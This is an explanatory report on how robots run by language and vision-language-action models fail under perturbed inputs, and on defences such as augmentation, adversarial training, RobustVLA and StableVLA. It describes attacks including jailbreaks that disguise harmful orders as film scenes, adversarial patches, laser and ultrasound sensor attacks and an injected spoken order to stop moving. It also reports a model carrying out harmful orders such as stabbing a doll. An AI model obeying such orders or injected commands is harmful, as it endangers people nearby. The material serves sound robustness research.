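# Defending robots run by language models against changed inputs: training, checking and the problem of certifying safety

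## How language models steer robots, and how small input changes make them fail

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text to produce language. Since about 2022, engineers have used LLMs to run robots. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words, the model combines it with images from the robot's cameras, and the robot moves. Conventional factory robots repeat motions that an engineer has programmed for one fixed setting, but a robot run by an LLM can attempt to clean up a spill in a kitchen that nobody has prepared for it. The drawback is that the robot's motion depends on how a neural network processes words and pixels, so rewording the instruction or slightly tilting a camera can change the motion even when the robot should still do the same thing.

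### Two ways to connect a language model to a robot

The older design uses the LLM as a planner. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides this design into four stages. First, the LLM receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and splits the goal into steps. Second, a translation stage turns each step into something the machine can execute, such as a call to a ready-made skill, a Python script or a motor command. Third, the motors and grippers carry out the step. Fourth, the robot's sensors detect the result and send it back to the LLM, which can revise the rest of the plan if a step has failed.

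Google's SayCan system of April 2022, described in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, is an early example of a language model steering a robot. For a spill, the LLM listed steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill. Separate software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder problem.

The second design removes the division. In 2023 Google researchers took an LLM that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. They called the result, RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA computes a movement from the current camera image and the instruction. The robot makes that movement, the camera records a new image, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Each action changes what the robot sees next, an arrangement engineers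 call a closed loop. A policy is anything that maps inputs to the next action, so a VLA is one kind of policy.

Engineers train the network mostly by imitation, adjusting it to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible given the accompanying images and instructions. This procedure does not force the network to respond to the parts of the input that a person would consider relevant.

The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), ran on four chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. Later VLAs are smaller. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and computes one second of movement in 73 milliseconds. This sequence of future actions is called an action chunk. Chunks make motion fast and smooth, but a robot that carries out a whole chunk acts on an image up to a second old.

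Many current systems combine the two designs. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family, a reasoning model called ER 2 plans the task and a VLA handles the motion (Innovation Post, *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*). The combination does not always help. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that general language models supervising a VLA did somewhat worse than the VLA alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap and helped with tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. The difference between the designs also matters for studying failures, because a planner that misreads an instruction produces a wrong plan in words or code, which a person or another program can inspect before anything moves, while a VLA produces only a list of coordinates.

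General-purpose models have also begun to control robot arms directly. In July 2026, the best one that Berman and colleagues tested completed 5.5% of a set of simulated arm tasks under direct control. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. Understanding Robots reports that Astra had a 95% success rate at putting a block in a bowl, a task set by the testing firm Robocurve, compared with 5% for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. But Astra pauses for seconds between movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge and struggled on those that needed precision.

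Google DeepMind released the specialised model Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026) describes it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA. Humanoid robots running it sorted car parts with 96% success in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Its main rivals are Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Generalist's GEN-1.5, Skild's models and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2. The general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra led a test, published by the firm Artificial Analysis on 25 November, in which language models write code to direct a simulated humanoid. It completed 61 of 100 attempts, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

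### Accidents, attacks and harmful orders

A perturbation is a change to an input that does not change what the robot should do. Many are accidental, such as when someone knocks the camera, the evening light comes in low, or a user says "grab" where the training data had "pick up". A perturbation is adversarial when someone has searched for a change that makes the robot fail, for instance by printing a patterned sticker (an adversarial patch) and placing it in view. The same rotated image can be accidental or adversarial depending on how it arose, and this affects how to measure a defence. Average performance over many accidental changes is informative because they are a sample of the conditions around the robot, but a good average can hide the worst case, which an attacker looks for.

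In a jailbreak, by contrast, the order itself is harmful and the model should refuse it, but the attacker disguises it, for example as a scene in a film, until the model accepts it. Huang and colleagues point out that jailbreaking a robot is harder than jailbreaking a chatbot, because the model must produce commands that the robot can execute. They add that it is also worse, because the danger depends on the surroundings. "Move forward" is harmless in an open hall but catastrophic next to a cliff or a person, so a filter that checks only the words cannot catch the danger. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots need layered guardrails that take the situation into account.

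Google's models have become better at resisting disguised orders, at least on Google's own test. The ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark contains hundreds of these orders, and kv.by reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. The 99.5% is for Argon, which helped to train Gemini Robotics 2.5, and not for the VLA that moves the robot.

Robustness also differs from safety. A robot is robust if it still completes its task when the inputs change, and safe if it does no harm. Nearly all experiments in this field report the success rate, the share of tasks completed, which measures only robustness. A robot that freezes whenever the light changes has a success rate of zero but will usually hurt nobody. A robot can also succeed at a harmful task. In September 2026, Robocurve gave models control of a pair of robot arms and asked them, in plain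 language and without any jailbreak, to do things such as stabbing a baby doll or heating a gas canister. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100 such orders and completed 62. Many of the attempts failed because of clumsiness or overheating hardware, so on this test a higher success rate means a more dangerous robot. In a milder example, a side experiment to the November humanoid test, seven of nine models broke a dish at least once although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

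### The measurements of 2024

Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, were among the first to measure what ordinary input changes do to such robots. Their title speaks of safety, but what they measured was success. They used VIMA, a model that maps a prompt of words and pictures to positions and angles for a simulated arm, and gave it four tasks:

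- put a named object into a container ("Visual Manipulation");
- find objects by a texture shown in a picture and put them into a container ("Scene Understanding");
- sweep a given number of objects into an area without crossing a line;
- carry an object through several containers in order and then return it.

The researchers ran 150 scenarios per task for each of four kinds of rewording and nine kinds of image change. Rewording lowered the success rate by 19.4 percentage points on average, and changed images lowered it by 29.1.

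The averages don't show how much the effect varied between changes. In Visual Manipulation, VIMA succeeded in 98.7% of scenarios with clean inputs, or 148 of 150. Heavy random noise lowered the image's similarity to the original to 0.055, on a standard score where 1 means identical, but VIMA still succeeded in 98.0% of scenarios, one fewer than before. Rotating the image by a random angle of at most two degrees left the similarity at 0.882 but cut success to 13.3%. Trimming 2% off the edges or slightly warping the corners did about as much damage. Together, these three changes account for 78% of the total loss from all nine.

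Misplaced objects probably don't explain the drop, because shifting the whole image by 5% of its size moves objects further than a two-degree turn does, and it left success at 90.0%. Another possible explanation, which Wu and colleagues did not test, is that the turn corrupts VIMA's second visual input, a segmentation map in which each pixel holds the number of the object it belongs to. Rotation, trimming and warping all resample the image, and resampling the map could scramble those numbers. VIMA depends heavily on the map, since inserting a false object there lowered success by about 24 points on average, while a white rectangle in the ordinary colour image lowered it by about 5. If scrambled numbers are the cause, part of the drop after a two-degree turn comes from VIMA's unusual input and would not carry over to a VLA whose only visual input is camera images.

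Another doubt is that some rewordings may have changed the instruction's meaning, in which case the robot's failure doesn't show a lack of robustness. A simple rewording turns "Put the red swirl block into the purple container" into "Place the crimson swirling block inside the violet receptacle". Others run to more than fifty words or replace every noun with something far-fetched ("whirligig structure" for a block). Wu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, to check whether each new version still carried the same information. For Visual Manipulation, 79% of the simple rewordings passed, but only 13% of those that replaced adjectives and 9% of those that replaced nouns. The simple rewordings are therefore the clearest evidence, and they reduced success from 98.7% to 76.7%.

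*On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Xian and colleagues, 2024) reported losses of 21.2% for changed words and 30.2% for changed images, across three robot systems. A newer version of the work, *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues), reports losses of 22.2% and 14.6%, one for each of two robot systems. Because the newer figures are not split by words and images, the lower 14.6% does not show that robots became less sensitive to changed images.

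### What counts as a small change

To state the problem exactly, Wu and colleagues take an instruction i and allow any instruction i′ within a distance ε of it. The attacker then chooses the allowed instruction that makes the correct actions least probable:

i_attack = the i′ with dist(i′, i) ≤ ε that minimises Σₜ log P(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, i′)

Here aₜ is the correct action at step t, sₜ is the state of the scene and hₜ is the history up to that point. The attacker succeeds if the robot takes any action other than aₜ, whereas a jailbreak is formulated as requiring one specific output. Paraphrase alone can therefore be enough to make a robot fail, although it is useless for most jailbreaks.

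The threat model is the set of allowed changes, which depends heavily on how one measures the distance between inputs. Counting changed letters puts "fork" close to "cork", although they call for different actions, and "red" far from "crimson", although they call for the same one. Wu and colleagues leave the measure open and try a fixed list of changes instead of solving the minimisation. In a separate run, they pick from the list for each scenario, favouring changes that disrupt the robot while keeping the input similar. This brought Visual Manipulation down to 50.0% for rewordings and 4.7% for image changes. A search over all permitted inputs could find more damaging changes.

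### How errors add up over a task

A robot task takes many steps, and one wrong step can ruin the ones after it. Wu and colleagues express this by saying that, with an error rate d per step, the probability of a mistake over T steps grows like d·T². That cannot be right as a statement about probability: for d = 0.01 and T = 50 it gives 25, and no probability exceeds 1. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error is

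1 − (1 − d)^T

which for the same numbers is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. It can never be more than d·T.

The bound on the expected number of lost steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length. If the first error spoils its own step and every later one, an error at step 1 of a 50-step task loses 50 steps, an error at step 2 loses 49, and so on down to 1. Multiplying each loss by the error rate and adding up gives d·T(T + 1)/2 = 0.01 × 50 × 51/2 = 12.75 lost steps. This is slightly too high because it also counts errors in runs that have already failed. The exact expectation is 10.9. For a task of 100 steps, the bound rises to 50.5, almost four times as much, while the chance of any error rises only to 63%.

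In this calculation, a perturbation changes d, the error rate per step. If d rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of an error within 50 steps rises from 39.5% to 92%. A change that looks minor at any single step can therefore make a long task fail.

The assumption that a robot never recovers from an error is pessimistic for some tasks. In a closed loop, the policy gets a new image after each movement or chunk of movements, so a gripper that has missed a cup can try again. Consistent with this, VIMA's success rate under rotation fell from 94.7% to about 48% on sweeping, where the order of the steps hardly matters, but from 48.0% to zero on the task that requires a fixed order. The loop can also make things worse, because a wrong movement may put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its error rate is higher.

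### LIBERO-Plus

By 2025 researchers had largely moved to LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a plate on the stove. Many VLAs scored above 90% on it. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives a reason to distrust such scores: a model trained on data from a simulator and tested in the same one can do well just by memorising the setup.

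In *LIBERO-Plus* (October 2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues tested ten models by changing one thing at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise or the layout of the objects. These are the success rates, in percent, of six of the ten models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
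|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

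Changes to the camera position and starting pose reduce performance the most. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, and some are, such as turning the camera by as little as two degrees. But the camera may also move to twice its original distance, or around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, which a person controlling the arm through that camera would notice.

A second camera on the robot's wrist explains part of the difference between models. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both views blacked out, success fell to almost zero.

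More worryingly, when the object layout changed, several models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target was in a new place. Fei and colleagues infer that the models had learned the target's usual position rather than what the target is.

Rewriting the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. Fei and colleagues ran two further experiments to check whether this reflected good language understanding. In the first, they deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the set of tasks that vary the object, and did much worse only on the longest tasks. In the second, they asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup. A policy that ignores the instruction will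 be unaffected by rewording, so a test of robustness to language is worth little unless it is paired with a test in which the new words require a different action.

Fei and colleagues extend this conclusion to almost all the models, but their own results don't support going that far. Rewording the instructions lowered the original OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points and π0's by 33.2, whereas it would not affect a model that ignored its instructions. The evidence for the conclusion is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT.

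Real disturbances also occur together. Fei and colleagues applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, a large number for this field. By comparison, NVIDIA calculates that a 90% success rate from 70 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. The pairs of changes consistently did more harm than the single changes would predict, so testing one change at a time overstates robustness. For example, if a moved camera alone preserved 60% of successes and noise alone preserved 80%, the researchers' measure would predict 48% for both together, and the actual figure would be lower.

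The obvious response is to train the model on these changes. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its success rate on their full benchmark of 10,030 tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which nearly removes the weakness that had looked most severe. With a changed starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

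Newer models have improved further. According to 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a Chinese news report, NEO-VLA scored 89.7% on LIBERO-Plus in November 2026, against 95.3% on the original LIBERO. The model has two billion parameters in its main network and processes pixels without a separate image encoder. The collapses in the table are those of 2025 models. But the seven kinds of change have been public since then, so any developer can now train for them.

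## The case for training the model to act the same when its inputs change

The most direct defence is to train the model on the changes it will meet. Fei and colleagues did this with OpenVLA-OFT and nearly removed its weakness to a moved camera. A perturbation, by definition, leaves the right action unchanged, so a network can learn the correct response from examples, as it learns everything else. The developer does this work once, during training. When the robot runs, no second program has to examine the image or the planned movement, so the robot reacts as quickly as before. It also finishes its task, whereas a check that halts the arm whenever the image looks odd may prevent an accident but leaves the task undone.

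### The training target

Let f be the policy, x a normal input and e a perturbation. The aim is

f(x + e) = f(x)

For image noise, x + e is ordinary addition of pixel values, but for a rotated image or a reworded instruction, it means x after the change.

This equation can't be the only aim, because a useless policy that outputs the same movement for every input satisfies it perfectly. OpenVLA-OFT had partly become such a policy, since it often ignored its instructions. Matching f(x) also doesn't help if f(x) is wrong. Developers therefore keep the ordinary imitation objective, which requires different actions for different tasks, and compare the output under the changed input with the action a that a person demonstrated.

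The simplest version is data augmentation. At each training step, the software picks a change at random, applies it to the image or the instruction, and keeps the demonstrated action as the right answer. With θ for the network's adjustable numbers and L for the loss (a measure of how far the output is from a), the objective is

minimise over θ the average, over demonstrations (x, a) and random e, of L(f_θ(x + e), a)

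Adversarial training replaces the random change with the most harmful one in a permitted set E:

minimise over θ the average, over demonstrations (x, a), of max_{e ∈ E} L(f_θ(x + e), a)

E is the threat model. Augmentation suits accidental changes, while adversarial training suits attacks. Adversarial training takes more compute because every training step includes a search for changes that make the model fail.

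### What augmentation can teach by mistake

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested augmentation against a coloured spotlight. Their software adjusted the lamp's colour, intensity, height and beam angle over 300 rounds to find the setting that most disturbed a simulated arm. The light cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% on three sets of LIBERO tasks to zero on all three. The researchers then trained the same model with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Under the worst spotlight, it succeeded 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of the time, close to its results in normal light.

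The defence worked by the usual measure, but the augmented model had become robust to coloured light by ignoring colour. When the researchers removed all colour from the images, it did as well as before, scoring 90.5% on the set where the undefended model scored 10.0%. The benchmark could not show this loss because LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to tell identical shapes apart by colour. On a physical arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed, the undefended model succeeded 78.8% of the time in normal light, and the augmented model 48.8%. About 90% of the augmented model's failures were grasps of the wrong ball.

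The problem is the choice of changes. Rotating the hue by up to 180 degrees can turn a red ball blue, while the training label still marks reaching for it as correct. Such a change alters the right action, so it isn't a perturbation. When Watanabe and colleagues repeated the training with the hue fixed and the other properties still varying, SmolVLA picked the right ball in 95.0% of 80 trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

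The repair worked much less well on π0.5, which reached 51.3% in normal light, and all its failures were colour errors. The undefended π0.5 had scored 47.5%, and most of its failures were also colour errors, so it seems to have been poor at using colour from the start. Careful augmentation can preserve a distinction that a model already makes, but it did not teach π0.5 to make this one.

### Training against the worst change found

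Watanabe and colleagues call their method adversarial training and write its objective with a maximum, but they approximate the maximum by random sampling because a real search required too much computation. The usual way to search for harmful pixel changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the permitted size, and repeats. This finds a harmful change but not necessarily the most harmful one, so "worst case" in this literature usually means the worst change that a short search found.

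*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to adversarial patches. Training starts with a patch of random values. The software makes the patch more harmful over several steps, adjusts the VLA's visual encoder (the part that turns pixels into features) to withstand it, and regularly starts again from a new random patch.

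In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training against patches that cover part of both camera views. Under attack, the training raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 22.2% to 96.2% on a LIBERO set in which the same scene can have different goals, and from 10.0% to 85.2% on long tasks. Success without the attack fell by less than one point in both cases.

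But those patches were designed to attack the original model. When Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against the trained model, its success rate was 85.4% on the first set and 43.8% on the long tasks. More than half of the gain from training disappeared on the long tasks. An attacker who can study the trained model is therefore much harder to defend against than one who reuses an old patch.

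The training takes 50,000 steps for each new set of tasks, a real drawback for a defence whose main attraction is that it needs little compute. Zhang and colleagues reduced this burden by reusing earlier training. They took two models trained on other task sets, subtracted each encoder's weights before adversarial training from its weights after, and added the average difference to the encoder of an undefended model. The two differences pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.094, so their average was shorter than either. Scaling the average up by a factor of 1.35, to match the mean length of the two differences, raised success under the original patches from 76.6% to 95.4% on the first set and from 62.0% to 79.4% on the long tasks. Some resistance to patches evidently carries over to new tasks, but it depends on the type of attack, since the same kind of transfer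 on the older OpenVLA left at most 2% success against a different type of patch.

Physical results are weaker. A printed patch lowered the average success rate of π0 policies on a tabletop arm from 68.0% to 20.3%, with 100 trials for each task and condition. With the patch present, adversarial training on the task itself raised the rate to 48.5% and the borrowed weights raised it to 45.8%, so each recovered a little over half of the loss.

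### How RobustVLA works

A patch defence covers one kind of change to one kind of input. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to cover changes to images, instructions, surroundings and the robot's own movements in a single training run. They call the method RobustVLA and apply it mainly to π0.

π0 produces an action chunk by starting with random numbers and moving them, over several steps, towards a sensible sequence of movements. The network supplies the direction of each step, and it learns to do so by a method called flow matching. Let A¹ be a demonstrated chunk, A⁰ random noise of the same size, and τ a number between 0 and 1. The training software mixes the two:

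A^τ = τA¹ + (1 − τ)A⁰

It then asks the network, v_θ, for the straight line between them:

u = A⁰ − A¹

L_π0 = average of ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − u‖²

Here o stands for the camera images and the instruction. With this sign, u points from the action to the noise, so the model steps in the opposite direction to produce an action. In an invented example where the action is a single number, the demonstrated movement is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ = 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2 and u is −1.2. If the network outputs −1.0, the loss is (−1.0 − (−1.2))² = 0.04.

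RobustVLA adds two terms to this loss. The input term applies a change ω to the images or the instruction and leaves the target u alone:

L_in = λ_in × average of ‖v_θ(A^τ, ω(o)) − u‖²

This is the training target given above, except that the demonstrated action replaces f(x). Three steps of PGD add pixel noise of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, in addition to ω.

The output term changes the demonstrated action instead. PGD looks for a small shift δ, at most 0.03 in any component of the action, that makes the loss as large as possible. The shifted action A¹ + δ gives a new mixture Â^τ and a new line, A⁰ − (A¹ + δ) = u − δ, so the term is

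L_out = λ_out × max over δ of the average of ‖v_θ(Â^τ, o) − (u − δ)‖²

The loss is largest when δ points the same way as the network's existing error, v_θ − u. The term therefore has the most effect on demonstrations that the network fits badly. Guo and colleagues also compare the term to label smoothing, a standard technique that stops a network from becoming too certain of one exact answer. The full objective is L_π0 + L_in + L_out, with both weights λ set to 1. Keeping the original loss, L_π0, protects performance on clean inputs.

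### Choosing which change to train on

With many possible changes, the software must decide which ω to use at each step. A random choice wastes time on changes that the model already handles. Always choosing the one that has done the most damage so far would neglect others that have had few trials. Guo and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, and use the upper-confidence-bound rule. At training step n, the software picks the perturbation i with the highest score:

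score(i) = r(i) + α√(ln n / nᵢ)

Here r(i) is the harm done by perturbation i, measured by how much it raises the flow-matching loss on the same demonstration and rescaled so that values are comparable over time. The count nᵢ is the number of times perturbation i has already been picked, and α, set to 1, controls how strongly the rule favours rarely picked perturbations.

The following numbers are invented. After 100 steps with three perturbations, the scores might be:

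| Perturbation | Earlier picks nᵢ | Harm r(i) | Bonus √(ln 100 / nᵢ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 60 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1.18 |
| Reworded instruction | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Rotated image | 10 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.28 |

The rule picks rotation, although dead pixels have done more harm, because rotation has been picked only ten times and the estimate of its harm is still uncertain. Suppose that estimate falls to 0.40 after the new training step. With 11 picks, rotation's score is then about 1.05, so the rule picks dead pixels in the next step.

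Anyone who reimplements the method should update the rule using the equations rather than the pseudocode in the appendix. The pseudocode puts a minus sign before the loss, which, taken literally, would favour the least harmful changes.

### What RobustVLA achieved

Guo and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO with 17 perturbations in four groups:

- five disturbances of the action, such as random noise, a constant offset and sudden spikes;
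- six of the image, including noise, dead pixels, rotation by up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 15%;
- three of the surroundings, namely changing light, three irrelevant objects and a push of 200 newtons;
- three of the instruction, which replace words, rearrange the sentence or add distracting text.

The table gives success rates in percent for some of them. The middle columns show versions of the method with one part removed.

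| Perturbation | π0 | Random augmentation | No input term | No output term | No selection rule | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian action noise | 31.4 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 36.0 |
| Constant action offset | 23.0 | 27.6 | 44.9 | 37.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian image noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 55.7 | 94.5 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 90.8 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
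| Shifted image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 89.2 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
| Replaced words | 78.7 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 91.3 |
| Distracting text | 79.2 | 56.7 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 80.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

The method raised success on perturbed inputs 14.0 points above π0's but lowered success on clean inputs by half a point. π0 had no training on these perturbations, so a model trained with random augmentation is a fairer comparison, and its average success was slightly below π0's. Random augmentation helped with dead pixels and noise but lowered success under distracting text by more than 20 points. Guo and colleagues think the randomly augmented model overfitted to a few easy perturbations.

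Their ablations support the more elaborate design. Removing the input term lowered performance by 11.8 points, removing the selection rule by 7.3 and removing the output term by 4.9. Without the selection rule, success with shifted images fell below that of the untreated π0, so the choice of changes matters as well as their variety.

The gains are uneven across the 17 perturbations, with image noise and dead pixels together accounting for almost half of the total improvement. Both scatter errors over individual pixels, and the PGD part of the input term also trains on small changes to individual pixels. When Guo and colleagues applied the method to OpenVLA, average success rose from 34.4% to 47.6%. The gains on image noise and dead pixels were again large, but success with rotated images rose only from 22.3% to 26.6%.

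The results are weakest for disturbed actions. The average success rate across the five action disturbances and the push rose from 43.2% to 51.2%, while the average across the eleven input changes rose from 73.2% to 90.4%. One reason is that the test disturbances are large. The Gaussian action noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, ten times the largest shift in training. However, doubling the training shift to 0.06 did not raise the average for action disturbances, and it lowered clean success to 93.9%.

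A deeper reason is that action noise doesn't change the input, so the argument for f(x + e) = f(x) doesn't apply to it. The model outputs a correct movement, and the motors then carry out a slightly different one. The model can't cancel random noise in advance. The robot has to correct its position afterwards, which requires experience of the positions it reaches after a mistake. Demonstrations rarely contain such positions, and shifting the demonstrated action by δ doesn't produce new camera images of them.

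RobustVLA took about 11 seconds per episode, the same as π0, because the two networks have the same structure. BYOVLA, which edits the image before the model processes it, took about 50 times as long and averaged 64.0%.

### Fewer demonstrations on a real arm

Guo and colleagues also trained policies for a physical arm on four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate, with 25 demonstrations per task. They disturbed the motor calibration, added a neon light and irrelevant objects, passed spoken instructions with dialect and odd word order through speech recognition, and applied the simulator's digital corruptions to the camera images. Without disturbance, every policy succeeded in every attempt. In 10 trials per task for each of the four types of disturbance, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

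A sceptic could reply that π0 simply needed more demonstrations. On one of the tasks, picking up a blue bowl, the researchers checked:

| Demonstrations | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

More data helped π0, but the second doubling added only five points. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, so the last row compares 26 successes with 38, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Robust training with 25 demonstrations led to a higher success rate than 100 demonstrations without it. This is a strong practical argument, because a person has to record every demonstration by hand, but it comes from a single simple task.

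### Attacks on cameras and microphones

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated six physical attacks on cameras and two on microphones. A laser can blind the image sensor or add coloured stripes to the picture. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, which then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the image. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image on its way from the sensor. Ultrasound or a modulated laser can also put inaudible signals into a microphone.

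As a defence, Lu and colleagues first trained four VLAs on clean data, then continued training them on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained a random camera attack of random strength. They call this adversarial training, but by the definitions above it is augmentation, because the method doesn't search for the worst attack.

The training helped much more against some attacks than others. On LIBERO's object tasks, under attacks of medium strength, OpenVLA's success rose from zero to 66.6% with ultrasound blur and from 34.0% to 85.2% with laser stripes, but only from 0.6% to 3.4% when electromagnetic interference cut off the images. On long tasks under projected light, its success fell from 14.0% to 11.8%, although Lu and colleagues write that performance improved across the board. They also write that the training reduced performance without attacks by about 3%, which matches the loss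 for OpenVLA. The average loss across all four models was 1.4 points, although π0 lost 7.8 points on long tasks.

They tested the defence only in simulation, and their tests on a physical arm give reason to doubt that the results carry over to real robots. In the simulator, strong light projection hardly affected π0, which still completed 97.8% of the object tasks. On the real arm, projection cut its success from 10 out of 10 to 1 out of 10. With cut-off images at medium strength, its success rate in simulation was 96.0%, but it failed all 10 trials on the real arm. The real task was different and ten trials are few, but gaps this large suggest that the simulated attacks were too mild for the newer models.

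Lu and colleagues trained no defence for the microphone, and the two attacks on it show the limits of training a model to act the same when its inputs change. One attack covers the spoken instruction with noise, so that the model receives no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97.6% of the time on object tasks, because each scene has only one task, but its success fell to 10.2% on the set where one scene can have several goals. There, the missing instruction was the only clue to the goal, and training can't recover information that never reached the model. The other attack appends an order to ignore the instruction and not move, which reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to between zero and 7.0%. A developer could train the model to disregard such additions, but then it would also disregard a user who really did change their mind. Telling the two apart requires information about who spoke,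 which the text alone doesn't contain.

### Robustness from the network's structure

Every method so far requires the developer to list the changes in advance. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no list can cover all real disturbances and that training on corrupted images often makes a model memorise particular noise patterns. They changed the network instead. In their measurements, much of the damage from a noisy image appeared in the projector, a small module that passes the visual encoder's features to the language model.

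The encoder describes each region of the image by many numbers, one for each channel. The new projector calculates how closely each pair of channels varies together across the image and turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1. Channels that respond to the same object should vary together and keep a high weight, while random noise should not. A second path uses an ordinary projector, because the new one alone loses fine detail needed for precise movements. The addition has fewer than 10 million parameters.

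Fu and colleagues compared StableVLA with VLA-Adapter, a model of the same size with an ordinary projector. Neither was trained on the test corruptions, although StableVLA was trained with the usual mild cropping and colour changes. Under the most severe of five levels of corruption, StableVLA's success rate was 70.2% on object tasks, compared with 29.3% for VLA-Adapter, and 45.3% on long tasks, compared with 26.2%. This is good evidence that changing a model's structure alone can make it more robust to image corruption. The method does not protect against changes to instructions or actions.

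Fu and colleagues report that, on a physical two-armed robot, StableVLA's success rate fell the least under noise, blur, oil on the lens and a plastic cover, but it started lower than that of the larger π0.5. In picking and placing, StableVLA fell from 80% to 62.5%, and π0.5 from 100% to about 70%. π0.5 still succeeded more often under corruption on three of the four tasks, which matters more to a user than the size of the drop.

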